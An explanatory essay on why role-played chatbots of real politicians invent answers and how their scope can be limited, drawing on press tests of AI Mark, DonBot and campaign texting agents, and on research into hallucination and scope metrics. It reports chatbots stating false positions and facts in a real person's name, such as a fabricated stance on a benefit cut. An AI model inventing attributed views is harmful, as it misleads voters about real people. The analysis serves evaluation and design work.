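# Why role-played chatbots with a restricted persona invent answers, and how their scope can be limited

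## How a chatbot is given a persona and a limited scope

A persona chatbot converses in the voice of a particular person or character, such as a wizard from a novel, a dead composer or a serving member of parliament. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys these systems and sorts their personas into three types. A demographic persona represents a whole group ("You are a mathematician") and draws on statistical stereotypes in the model's training text. A character persona represents an established figure, real or fictional, and developers build it from biographies, novels and films. An individualized persona is based on one person's messages, preferences and habits, and changes as new data come in. A politician's chatbot has a character persona, which is also partly individualized when the politician's own office supplies the material.

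The operator, meaning whoever sets the chatbot up, rarely wants it to talk about everything. An MP's office may want it only to explain the MP's positions and help with housing repairs. These permitted subjects and tasks are the chatbot's scope. The chatbot can fail by leaving its scope, for example by writing limericks, or by staying on a permitted subject but stating, in the MP's name, an opinion the MP has never expressed. Both failures embarrass the office, and preventing one often doesn't prevent the other.

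### The parts of the system

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast collection of books, articles, computer code and forum conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting such text well requires modelling the people in it. For example, to continue a speech by Barack Obama, the program needs some model of him. One general model can therefore speak as many different people whom nobody programmed into it. But this first stage of training rewards likely continuations, and a likely sentence about what an MP ate for breakfast may be false.

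In a second stage, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Instruction training uses examples of requests and good responses. Preference training adjusts the model towards replies that human or automated raters prefer. Marks and colleagues describe this stage as refining one character, "the Assistant", while leaving the underlying predictor in place, though they are unsure how complete that account is. The stage shapes the model's manners, its obedience to instructions and some general refusals. It cannot teach the model the limits of one MP's chatbot, because the model's developers do not know them. It can also train the model to fit its replies to what the user seems to believe or want, a fault known as sycophancy.

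The operator's own control begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose chatbots in *OffTopicEval*. These are a fair guide to what a system prompt contains: a primary role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviours, rules for resisting users who try to override the instructions, a fallback reply for out-of-scope requests, and examples of good answers and good refusals.

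AI companies want their models to give such prompts authority. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models compares the operator to an employer. Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and an operator may assign a persona or confine Claude to the product's core use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. However, a system prompt is text that the model weighs along with the rest of the conversation, so it does not strictly enforce limits. Where a prompt neither covers nor excludes a request, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards helping, guided by the spirit of the operator's instructions. For example, a support chatbot for one software product can typically help with a general coding question. An operator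 who lists the permitted subjects without forbidding others can therefore expect the chatbot to answer some questions outside the list.

The next part is the persona file, which is everything the operator supplies about the person, such as a description, speeches, positions and sample answers. For AI Mark, a chatbot of the British MP Mark Sewards built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the file contained his stances, speeches and typical casework answers, according to Sewards in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*. An operator can put the file into the prompt or train the model further on it. According to Chen and colleagues, prompting needs no training and suits new personas, but the model can take in only so much text at once. They describe further training as highly effective, but it must be repeated for each new persona, and information can be lost when developers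 turn raw documents into training dialogues. With either method, the file determines what the model has to go on about the person, but every file about a human being has gaps, and the file does not control how the model responds when a question falls into one.

Long files require document search, known as retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, software finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model. Chen and colleagues credit the method with greatly reducing factual errors. Operators often add a grounding rule, which requires replies to be based on the supplied documents. The search only selects passages for the model to read, so the model can still draw on everything it learned in training and still tends to produce a likely next sentence.

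Filters sit outside the model, so they can stop a message whatever the model would have done with it, which a prompt cannot guarantee. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) describes a filter that screens questions to a visitors' chatbot for Hsinchu, Taiwan. It first sorts each question into tourism, questions about the chatbot itself, and everything else, and refuses the last group. It then measures how close the question is in meaning to the stored documents, and by default lets the model answer only if the similarity is at least 0.70. Other filters check the finished reply and can block or replace it. A filter's reliability depends on the test it uses. For example, a question about a new bus lane may pass a similarity test because it is close in meaning to a speech about bus fares, even though the speech contains nothing about bus lanes.

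### Four kinds of question

An imaginary MP, Anna Thorley, has a chatbot limited to transport, housing and constituency business. Its persona file holds her voting record, her standard replies on housing repairs and a dozen speeches, including one in favour of a £2 cap on bus fares. Neither the file nor the public record contains anything about a bus lane on Mill Road, which is within the chatbot's scope, or about biscuits, which are outside it.

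| Kind of question | Example | Within scope? | Does a source answer it? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic, documented | "Do you support the £2 bus fare cap?" | Yes | Yes | Her position, as in the speech |
| On-topic, undocumented | "Should Mill Road get a bus lane?" | Yes | No | Abstention, perhaps with an offer to pass the question on |
| Off-topic, about the person | "What is your favourite biscuit?" | No | No | Abstention |
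| Off-topic task | "Write me a poem about the sea." | No | Does not apply | Abstention |

Abstention here means telling the user that the answer is not known or that the chatbot will not give one.

Even a perfect topic limit would not stop the model from inventing an MP's views on permitted subjects. It would block the biscuit question and the poem, and correctly allow the question about bus fares. It would also allow the question about a bus lane, because transport is a permitted subject. The model has only a speech on fares and a general idea of how MPs talk, so it is very likely to answer with a sentence such as "I have long backed a bus lane on Mill Road". That is worse than an invented answer about biscuits, because a resident of Mill Road might vote on it. An operator who tightens the topic limit after every silly headline will be preventing the harmless inventions and leaving the harmful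 ones.

Whether a question is in scope is separate from whether its answer is documented. If Thorley once told a local paper that she likes ginger nuts, the biscuit question has a documented answer but is still off-topic. The chatbot can also invent details when answering a documented question. It may report her position on fares correctly and then add a made-up story about the bus she took to school.

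### Three terms for what goes wrong

A scope violation is a reply, other than a refusal, to a request outside the scope. An invented answer is a statement about the persona's views, tastes or life that neither the persona file nor the public record supports. A reply can be both, as when the chatbot makes up the persona's taste in biscuits. The poem about the sea is a scope violation, and it is also an invented answer if it gives the persona a made-up childhood in Whitby. The bus lane reply is an invented answer to a request within the scope.

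Researchers more often write about character hallucination, meaning replies that do not fit the assigned character's facts, knowledge or values. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, gave the standard example of someone from ancient Rome being asked how to write Python code. The Roman should be confused, but a chatbot playing the Roman may start coding. The term covers more than invented answers, because the Python code makes no claim about the Roman's life. Tests for character hallucination have a narrower aim, and *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes them as checks on whether a character's answers go beyond its time period or fictional world.

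*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models playing 40 real and fictional characters. One set of questions asked whether the character knew of a modern concept or outside figure, and the right answer was always no. A separate set asked something concrete about the same concept or figure and gave five options, of which the right one was to decline to answer. GPT-5.5 got 86.9% of the first set right and 45.2% of the second, while Gemini 3.5 Flash got 94.0% and 64.4%. In some cases a model denied knowing an outside figure but still picked the factually correct option. When told to play that figure instead and asked to confirm the fact, GPT-5.5 did so in 98.3% of these cases and Gemini in all of them. So the models could state the fact but failed to withhold it when playing a character who shouldn't know it. Results may differ in open conversation, where there is no ready-made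 option to decline, and *CHARM* leaves that for later work.

The Roman who writes Python is using a real skill that the character should not have, and many of the *CHARM* errors are likewise facts that the character should not know. In the case of Thorley's bus lane, the chatbot has no fact to hold back. If it makes up a plausible opinion in her usual tone, it breaks no boundary of period or universe, so a chatbot could score perfectly on a test of those boundaries and still invent a position for every gap in its file. Good results on character hallucination are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will not invent answers.

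### Invention in fiction and about real people

In much of this field, chatbots are meant to invent details. Shao and colleagues start from a character's Wikipedia page, have a language model list scenes that probably took place, and then have it write each scene out with dialogue and private thoughts. They openly describe using "manufactured details", and they train each character on roughly 1,400 to 2,200 such scenes. Nobody knows what Beethoven's father said to him on a given morning, but a Beethoven chatbot that declined to discuss it would be dull to talk to. Lord Voldemort, also on their list, is fictional, so an invented detail about him can be wrong only if it contradicts the books.

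People consult a chatbot that plays a serving politician to learn the politician's actual views. If the chatbot invents an answer, it credits a real person with a statement or opinion that nobody can trace to that person. The attribution is false even if the guess happens to be right, because readers cannot tell the guess from a report of the politician's views.

Role-play can be honest under Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic applies honesty rules to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A chatbot that plays a pirate at a user's request, for example, deceives no one. Thorley's chatbot is only partly performative in this sense. Her constituent knows that a machine is producing the voice but takes the position on Mill Road as hers, as her office intended when it put the chatbot online. The constitution also forbids operators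 to have Claude give false information that could deceive the user. A banner reading "parody" would make the chatbot's answers performative, but it would also make the chatbot useless as a guide to what she thinks.

Some of a persona's answers are inferences, which fall between reporting what a person has said and inventing it. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how models make up profiles of their own users, sorts claims in a way that also works well for personas. A claim is grounded when the user has stated it ("I went rock climbing last weekend"), a reasonable inference when evidence points to it (a user still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl), and a stereotype when it follows only from the type of person (a software engineer must have a modern flat). In Thorley's case, her support for the fare cap is grounded, her probable opposition to scrapping it next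 year is a reasonable inference, and her love of strong tea is a stereotype. Stereotypes are invented answers. With a real politician, it seems safest to treat inferences as invented too, unless the reply labels the inference and points to the speech behind it.

### Three rates a test should report

A single score cannot capture all this. A useful test of a persona chatbot reports three rates:

- correct answers within scope: of the on-topic questions that the sources answer, the share that the chatbot gets right;
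- abstention outside scope: of the off-topic requests, the share that it declines;
- invented answers within scope: of all on-topic questions, the share whose reply contains at least one unsupported statement about the person.

The first rate is used to detect over-refusal, which means declining questions the chatbot was meant to answer. Without it, a chatbot that refused every question would appear to perform perfectly.

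Existing tests of scope tend to omit the third. Lei and colleagues measure the share of in-scope questions that a chatbot accepts and the share of out-of-scope ones that it refuses, and combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

score = 2 × acceptance × refusal ÷ (acceptance + refusal)

In English, the largest Qwen-3 model tested accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of plainly off-topic ones, but it refused only 28.70% of off-topic questions disguised as on-topic ones. The two refusal rates average 64.01%, and the overall score is 77.77%. These figures show how well the model kept to its scope, but accepting a question means only that it did not refuse, and nobody checked whether its answers were right.

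This formula can reward a persona chatbot for inventing answers. Suppose that two versions of Thorley's chatbot face 100 on-topic questions, of which her file answers 60. Both versions answer those 60 correctly and refuse every off-topic request, but for each of the other 40 questions, the first makes up a position and the second abstains. Under the formula, the first version scores 100 because it accepts all the on-topic questions and refuses all the off-topic requests. The second scores 75 because it accepts only 60% of the on-topic questions. The three rates capture the relevant difference, since both versions get 100% for correct answers and 100% for abstention, but the first gets 40% for invented answers and the second gets zero.

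The third rate takes the most work to measure, because a single sentence can mix reports and inventions. An assessor can start with *PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating persona chatbots over several turns. It breaks an answer into single, explicit factual claims that can be checked independently, such as whether a company the persona mentions exists. Tastes and opinions, such as Thorley's views on bus lanes, need a different check because no register lists them. The assessor has to search the persona file and the public record for support, and count the claim as invented if neither has any.

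## What political chatbots refused and what they made up

On 5 August 2025 Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, launched AI Mark, a chatbot version of himself. Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency, had built it for free. Visitors asked questions aloud, and it answered in a synthetic copy of the MP's voice. Firstpost's *‘UK’s first virtual MP’* (2025) reproduces his launch posts, in which he offered it as an extra way to reach him on "local casework and policy issues", a fair description of its scope.

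The GPT-4o mini chatbot drew on Mark Sewards's social media profiles and past correspondence with constituents, as well as his speeches and casework answers, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *Mark Sewards MP halts AI ‘robo MP’ experiment*. Sewards writes that he tested it extensively before the launch and sent it to journalists first because he expected them to try to break it.

### AI Mark meets the press

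For PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, a reporter questioned the Sewards chatbot for an hour on launch day. It mostly repeated Labour's positions on policy. It refused to write a speech for Parliament, name a favourite former prime minister or rank the parties "by vibes". When the reporter asked for Sewards's personal opinions, it often replied that it was only an AI model.

AI Mark gave full answers to sillier questions. It said that Sewards would be a potato if he were a vegetable, "sturdy and dependable", that he would probably enter the House of Commons to Bill Withers's "Lean on Me", and that his drag name would be Mark my Words. It also wrote a Tinder profile for Sewards, who has a wife and children, describing him as "seeking someone who shares a heart for community".

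The reporter also asked about Tony Blair's decision to join the Iraq war. AI Mark replied that the decision had divided Labour, hurt public trust and made the party more cautious about military action abroad. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He told PoliticsHome that the chatbot was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had fed it. Outsiders cannot check the private letters in the file, so this may be true. But the reply also resembles the account in any short history of the Labour Party, and GPT-4o mini's training text surely included many of those. Either way, a constituent could not tell whether the reply was Sewards's view or a summary of common opinion.

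Other reporters got different results. Miller's *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*, in *The Washington Post*, describes several conversations with AI Mark. The chatbot would not comment on Donald Trump or on Keir Starmer, the prime minister, but it readily talked about supporting Leeds United. When Miller asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, it replied that its knowledge base did not contain that information. PC Gamer's *UK politician unveils dead-eyed, Pixar-looking AI doppelganger* reports that, the day after the launch, the chatbot said unprompted that Sewards wanted more funding for state education, then refused to give his views on education.

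The most serious error came when a reporter from the newspaper *Metro* asked AI Mark about cutting Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, the chatbot claimed that Sewards opposed the cut, although he had voted for it.

The table sorts these exchanges by the four kinds of question, with casework and policy as the scope.

| Kind of question | Declined | Answered |
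|---|---|---|
| On-topic, documented | His views on education | Labour's positions on several policies; a false claim that he opposed a benefit cut |
| On-topic, undocumented | His constituents' most important issues | The Iraq war |
| Off-topic, about the person | His favourite former prime minister | Vegetable, entrance song, drag name, dating profile |
| Off-topic task | A speech for Parliament; a ranking of the parties | A haiku about Nigel Farage; a biscuit for each party; relationship advice |

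Some placements are debatable. The dating profile is also a writing task, and a speech for Parliament is closer to an MP's work than anything else in the bottom row. Still, if the chatbot had refused exactly the requests outside its scope, the two lower rows would contain only refusals and the top row would contain none.

Political sensitivity predicts the refusals better. AI Mark avoided Trump, Starmer and former prime ministers, and Jackson (2025) reports in *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* that news outlets found it also would not discuss the death penalty or other MPs. Sewards recalls that a person from Ukraine tried, in long conversations, to make the chatbot declare support for a repressive regime, and failed. Yet a reporter got a dating profile from it within an hour, probably because developers train models to be careful with contentious opinions but have little reason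 to train them to be careful with trivial subjects such as vegetables.

The wording of a request seems to have mattered even on politics. AI Mark refused to rank the parties, citing respect for all of them, but it matched each one to a biscuit and described Reform's as "straightforward" but said it "can be polarizing". It would not insult other politicians, but it wrote a "spicy" haiku about Farage, Reform's leader.

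The silliest answers did the least harm. Nobody would think Sewards meant it when told that he would be a potato. The dating profile contradicts the public record, but readers can easily see that it is a joke. The Iraq reply and the claim about Universal Credit are more likely to mislead, because both sound like things a Labour MP might say. A constituent could repeat the Universal Credit claim in good faith and be wrong about how her own MP had voted. As with the bus lane on Mill Road, a perfect topic limit would not have stopped either of these answers, though it would have blocked the dating profile.

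When Miller asked about constituents' priorities, AI Mark rightly declined to answer because it lacked the information. "I am only an AI model" is a poor reason for withholding an opinion, because it applies equally to every answer the chatbot gives in Sewards's name. AI Mark gave that reason and then picked an entrance song, so it was not applying a rule about sources.

### What the press tests leave open

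A reporter's test can show that a chatbot sometimes produces a certain kind of output, but not how often. PoliticsHome does not report how many questions its reporter asked, so the whimsical answers may have been one in three or one in thirty. Reporters also choose questions that are likely to produce a story, and these differ from the questions of constituents with problems such as a broken streetlight.

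These tests cannot identify causes either. The false claim about Universal Credit could have come from a persona file that lacked a record of the vote, or from the stereotype that Labour MPs oppose benefit cuts. It could also have begun with a faulty transcription, since visitors had to speak, and Jackson notes that *The Guardian* found the chatbot struggled with a strong Yorkshire accent. Separating these explanations would require the system prompt, the persona file and the exact text that reached the model, none of which the reports include.

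After the launch-day test, Sewards told PoliticsHome that he would "tighten" the chatbot. PC Gamer's conversation with it the next day was much more frustrating. The difference may be due to the new limits, if they were already in force, to the different questions, or to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Tighter limits, fewer answers

PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports that Sewards added safeguards to the chatbot after the site's reporter tested it. He also dealt with the Farage haiku, which he points out had the wrong number of syllables.

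According to Sewards's later account, AI Mark needed looser limits to hold useful conversations, but loosening them even slightly raised the risk that it would write dating profiles on request. After thousands of conversations, he made the limits so strict that the chatbot responded only to key phrases or sentences. By then, some constituents had received answers about potholes, streetlights and housing. But Sewards read every transcript to avoid missing a constituent's question, so the project saved him no time, and he retired it.

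Sewards's account is valuable because he ran the chatbot and had good reason to want it to work. He treats the limits as one setting to raise or lower, which may be part of the difficulty. A single setting cannot distinguish a question about potholes that the file covers from one that it doesn't, so making it strict enough to prevent invented answers also blocks documented ones. Sewards reports no figures for invented or blocked answers, and he used a small model from 2024, so his experience does not show that every persona chatbot must end up matching key phrases.

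### Two chatbots made by opponents

Unlike Sewards, who supplied his own persona file, Don Beyer did not give permission for the chatbot that imitated him. In 2024 Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress in Virginia, built DonBot to stand in for Beyer, the Democratic incumbent, in an online debate that Beyer did not plan to attend. DonBot used an OpenAI model and drew on Beyer's official websites, press releases and federal election data.

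*Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent*, a Reuters story published by KSL, describes a limited test of DonBot, the stand-in for Beyer, before the debate. DonBot gave straightforward answers on gun control and abortion and often cited Beyer's website. It rejected the reporter's suggestion of bombing Nebraska and usefully noted that its answer was inferred rather than taken from Beyer's own words.

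But DonBot also replied that it had not officially endorsed anyone for president, although Beyer had endorsed Kamala Harris. Most likely, the supplied material did not mention the endorsement, and the model concluded that Beyer had not made one. If so, it could have truthfully said that it had no information about an endorsement. Instead, it made a false claim about a real person that could easily be mistaken for a cautious answer.

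When asked about aid to Israel during the debate, DonBot said it would oppose any proposal to withhold all aid and weapons. Reuters' *Virginia congressional candidates debate incumbent’s AI* reports that Beyer had voted against additional aid in April 2024 but had also voted in the past to fund Israel's defensive capabilities. DonBot may have guessed his position correctly, but the hypothetical proposal went beyond anything he had voted on, and Reuters mentions no label marking the answer as an inference. The stream peaked at fewer than 20 viewers on YouTube, so the guess probably misled very few people.

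In August 2026, the campaign of Scott Wiener, a candidate for Congress in San Francisco, launched ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that parodied his rival Connie Chan and offered a menu of topics such as "Blocking Housing". Barmann (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* that he asked it about homelessness, which was not on the menu. The chatbot replied in character that it was "not equipped" to share its record on that, and steered him back to the listed topics. In this one reported example, it kept to its scope better than AI Mark had.

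When asked about public transport, one of its listed topics, the chatbot said it loved "a good delay" and then brought up Chan's vote against a rapid bus lane on Geary Boulevard. The vote comes from her record, but Wiener's campaign made up the enthusiasm. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic* quotes a campaign spokesman as saying that "no lies were told" and reports that he called the chatbot 100% Chan's record. Chan's spokesman objected that Wiener was putting false words in her mouth. Both descriptions can fit a reply that combines a documented vote with an invented attitude. Parody gives readers some warning, but they still have to work out which parts of a reply come from Chan's record.

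Waldron (2026) reports in *‘Apologize and take it down’* that Wiener's campaign launched the chatbot on a Monday and withdrew it that Friday.

### The texting agents of the 2026 midterms

A much larger use of the technology drew less attention. In the campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections, companies sold AI agents that text with voters on a candidate's behalf. KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* describes platforms that train bots to sound like the candidates themselves. Some agents don't pose as the candidate. The one CBS News tried for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, in a demonstration unconnected with the real campaign, introduced itself as an agent from the "Trump 2024 team".

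Tom Carroll, the founder of Convos, told CBS News that a campaign supplies its website, speeches and press releases, and that "our agent will only ever discuss that information". Vector Political, a Democratic firm that sometimes works with Convos, uses a second bot to check the texting agent's answers before they go out. Vector said it had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations. At that scale, many voters would get invented answers even if the bot rarely produced them.

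Neither CBS News nor KIOS reports an independent test of these claims. In its demonstrations, CBS News asked the Convos agent whether it was a campaign worker, and the agent replied that it was a digital assistant. That reply is reassuring about disclosure, but it does not show how the agent handles a question its material cannot answer. The warnings also come from people with a stake in the matter. Nathan Rifkin, who told KIOS that such chatbots might give false information or say horrific things in the candidate's voice, runs a company that sells rival organising tools.

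Carroll's claim is also hard to take literally. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, described to CBS News a conversation of 30 to 45 minutes in which a woman told the agent how she had come to terms with her parents' racism. The agent acknowledged how much she had shared and asked her why. Press releases don't contain replies like these, and Vector promotes this kind of listening as the product's strength. A campaign needs to know only whether the agent ever states a position or a fact about the candidate that is not in the supplied material. A vendor could test that with a few hundred questions and publish the result.

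Ashley, an earlier telephone bot from the company Civox, did undergo an outside test. It called voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. *Congressional candidate’s voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) reports that Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information in an off-topic conversation. Its models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about the 2026 agents from this result. But a demonstration that stays with the candidate's positions is a weak test, because it would have missed this failure.

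### Counting the errors

Researchers measure error rates by fixing the questions in advance and scoring every answer. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, is doing this with general chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It put real voters' questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question, which a reporter testing only one chatbot could not discover.

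Anthropic objected that the researchers had accessed Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the results with those from the web version and found them similar. None of the seven products was playing a politician, so the percentages do not apply to persona chatbots.

*You Always Get an Answer* (Kaate, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem because it tested chatbot personas. In the experiment, 54 people, mostly researchers, questioned a persona. The team built two personas, Linda and Mark, from a survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI. Each represented a cluster of similar respondents. The chatbot searched the survey data and was instructed to keep to the persona and the data.

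Each participant had to answer seven questions about the persona. One was a trap, a controlled version of the Mill Road question. It asked how the persona felt about using generative AI to write social media posts, a topic the survey had not covered. Participants could record that the persona opposed this, favoured it, was not sure, refused to answer, or gave no answer, and only the last was correct.

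The persona gave a plausible but unfounded answer to 28 of the 54 participants (52%). Of those 28, 16 then recorded a wrong answer, or 57%, the figure the study reports. Those 16 are 30% of all participants. The table splits the same 54 people in two ways.

| What the persona's reply did | Participants | Recorded a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a plausible unfounded answer | 28 | 16 (57%) |
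| Gave no such answer | 26 | 1 (4%) |
| Mentioned that the data were missing | 39 | 6 (15%) |
| Did not mention it | 15 | 11 (73%) |

The 52% figure depends on what counts as a plausible answer, which the paper defines in two ways. Its methods section counts a reply only if the persona did not explicitly say it could not answer. Yet in 14 of the 28 replies counted, the persona mentioned the missing data and then answered anyway. In one, it told the participant that the survey gave no clear indication, then added that 43% of the group had little confidence in social media companies' use of computer programs to spot false information. That figure was presumably a real survey result about a related subject. If only the replies that did not mention the missing data count as inventions, the rate falls to 14 in 54, or 26%.

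The measure of acceptance is also rough. Participants who ticked "not sure" counted as wrong, although some may have understood that the data were missing. One remarked that the persona had "no specific information so I'm not sure". Kaate and colleagues also did not randomly assign participants to receive unfounded answers. Participants worded their own questions, and the replies varied. The gap between 57% and 4% is too wide to be chance, but differences in how people asked may explain part of it.

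With 54 participants, the true rate of unfounded answers to this question could be from about 39% to 65%, and another question or model could produce a quite different rate. The study is still informative about claims like Carroll's, because some answers went beyond the approved material even though the software searched that material and its prompts told the model to keep to it. The designers had expected these measures to prevent such answers.

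Kaate and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having an AI check each answer against the data and rewrite it until the data support it. Vector's second bot sounds similar. Such a check would have to catch more than false statements, because half of the unfounded answers in Kaate and colleagues' experiment included an accurate statement that the data were missing.

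## Why the model answers when the persona file is silent

Anna Thorley's persona file doesn't mention biscuits. A press officer with the same file, asked for her favourite biscuit, would notice the gap and either check with her or decline to answer, but her chatbot will probably name one. This is partly because of how language models produce replies and partly because of what developers reward in training. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others, and hardly any of it comes from tests that ask about a real person's tastes.

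### A reply drawn from many people

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that when the text opens with a description of a character, the most plausible continuation is whatever we would expect from someone who fits that description. They compare the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance.

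Many different people fit any short description. Shanahan and colleagues therefore picture the model as keeping a whole range of characters in play, which narrows as the conversation goes on. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) adopts this picture and describes a role prompt as a way to make the model favour characters that suit the task. A simple equation captures the idea, which Shanahan and colleagues put in words:

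P(answer | question, persona) = Σₕ P(answer | question, h) × P(h | persona)

Here h is one kind of person who might fit the persona. P(h | persona) is the weight the description gives to that kind of person, and P(answer | question, h) is the chance that such a person would give that answer. We multiply the two for each kind of person, and the Σ means that we add up the results. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model contains anything like a list of people. The equation describes only the model's replies, so it doesn't require such a list.

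Suppose that Thorley's file leaves three kinds of MP plausible. The figures are made up.

| Kind of MP | Weight | Chocolate digestive | Ginger nut | Another biscuit | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys light questions | 60% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Would rather discuss policy | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Guards her private life | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| **The chatbot's reply** | | **43%** | **15%** | **28%** | **14%** |

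The chance of a chocolate digestive is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43. If Thorley actually prefers ginger nuts, the chatbot gives the right answer about one time in seven. Its most likely answer is a stereotype, the most common answer among people like her. A longer file helps only if the extra material is relevant to the question. Another dozen speeches on transport would give the model more information about her politics, but MPs who want cheap bus fares probably eat much the same biscuits as other MPs.

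Every MP in the table knows her own favourite biscuit, and those who decline to name it do so out of reserve rather than ignorance. The model doesn't have this fact about Thorley, but it is predicting the words of people who know their own favourites, and they seldom say "I don't know". That answer is natural only for a character other than Thorley, such as an assistant who answers questions about her. If this is right, a chatbot that speaks as "I" should invent more of her tastes than one that calls her "she". It would be easy to test this by giving both chatbots the same file and questions.

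The same thing happens with the Mill Road question, but here the file makes matters worse. Thorley's speech on the fare cap leads the model to give more weight to MPs who favour public transport, most of whom would back a bus lane. The chatbot therefore invents a firmer position, closer to her known views, than it would without the speech. A reader who knows her record would find it quite believable.

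Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They say it is unclear how well their account fits models that have been through the later stages, as every commercial chatbot has. Marks and colleagues think the underlying predictor remains after those stages, but they are also unsure. The equation is best read as describing a starting tendency, which later training can strengthen or weaken.

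### Why a steady answer proves little

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues describe what happens when a chatbot plays the first part. It doesn't settle on an object. It produces each answer to fit the answers before it, and when the human gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the human then has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A player who had really chosen an object at the start could not do this. (A chatbot could avoid the problem by writing its choice in hidden notes, as the paper points out.)

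Thorley's biscuit is like the secret object. Once the chatbot has said "chocolate digestive", those words are part of the text, and its later replies will tend to agree with them. A user who asks again in the same conversation may get the same answer, with a childhood memory added. To check whether the chatbot invented the answer, the user has to ask in a new conversation, where the earlier reply isn't part of the text.

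Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating an answer several times as a general test of whether the model is making it up. Invented answers should vary widely in meaning, while answers based on stored information, right or wrong, should stay much the same. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as the champions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example in which the test works. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Answers that vary this much are good evidence that a model doesn't have the fact.

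Steady answers are weaker evidence, because a strong stereotype also produces them. Some biscuits, for example, are much more popular than others, whereas no date stands out as the typical birthday. The operator's temperature setting also matters. It controls how often the software picks a less likely token, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. The chocolate digestive, with its 43%, could then come back every time, and we would learn hardly more from ten identical answers than from one.

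The model's own probabilities may not settle the matter either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its first stage of training, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some outputs over others. If nobody has recorded a persona's tastes, questions about them have no right answer against which to check calibration.

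### The reward for guessing

Developers could in principle train a model not to answer when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that current training does too little of this, and that the problem of invented answers begins before anyone grades the model's answers.

Their proof compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid when half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. They show that a base model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging. For a stranger's birthday, judging is close to tossing a coin, so nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. They also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once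 is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all.

Thorley's favourite biscuit appears nowhere in the training text. The proof about birthdays doesn't apply exactly here, because it assumes that the answers follow no pattern, and tastes do follow one. A guess about a biscuit will be right more often than a guess about a birthday and will also sound more convincing.

Whether such errors are inevitable is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model makes them on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never makes them, by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. The results differ because Xu and colleagues compare a model with a function that answers every input correctly, whereas Kalai and colleagues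 let the system decline. A persona chatbot is allowed to decline, so its operator can avoid invented answers by accepting that it will answer fewer questions.

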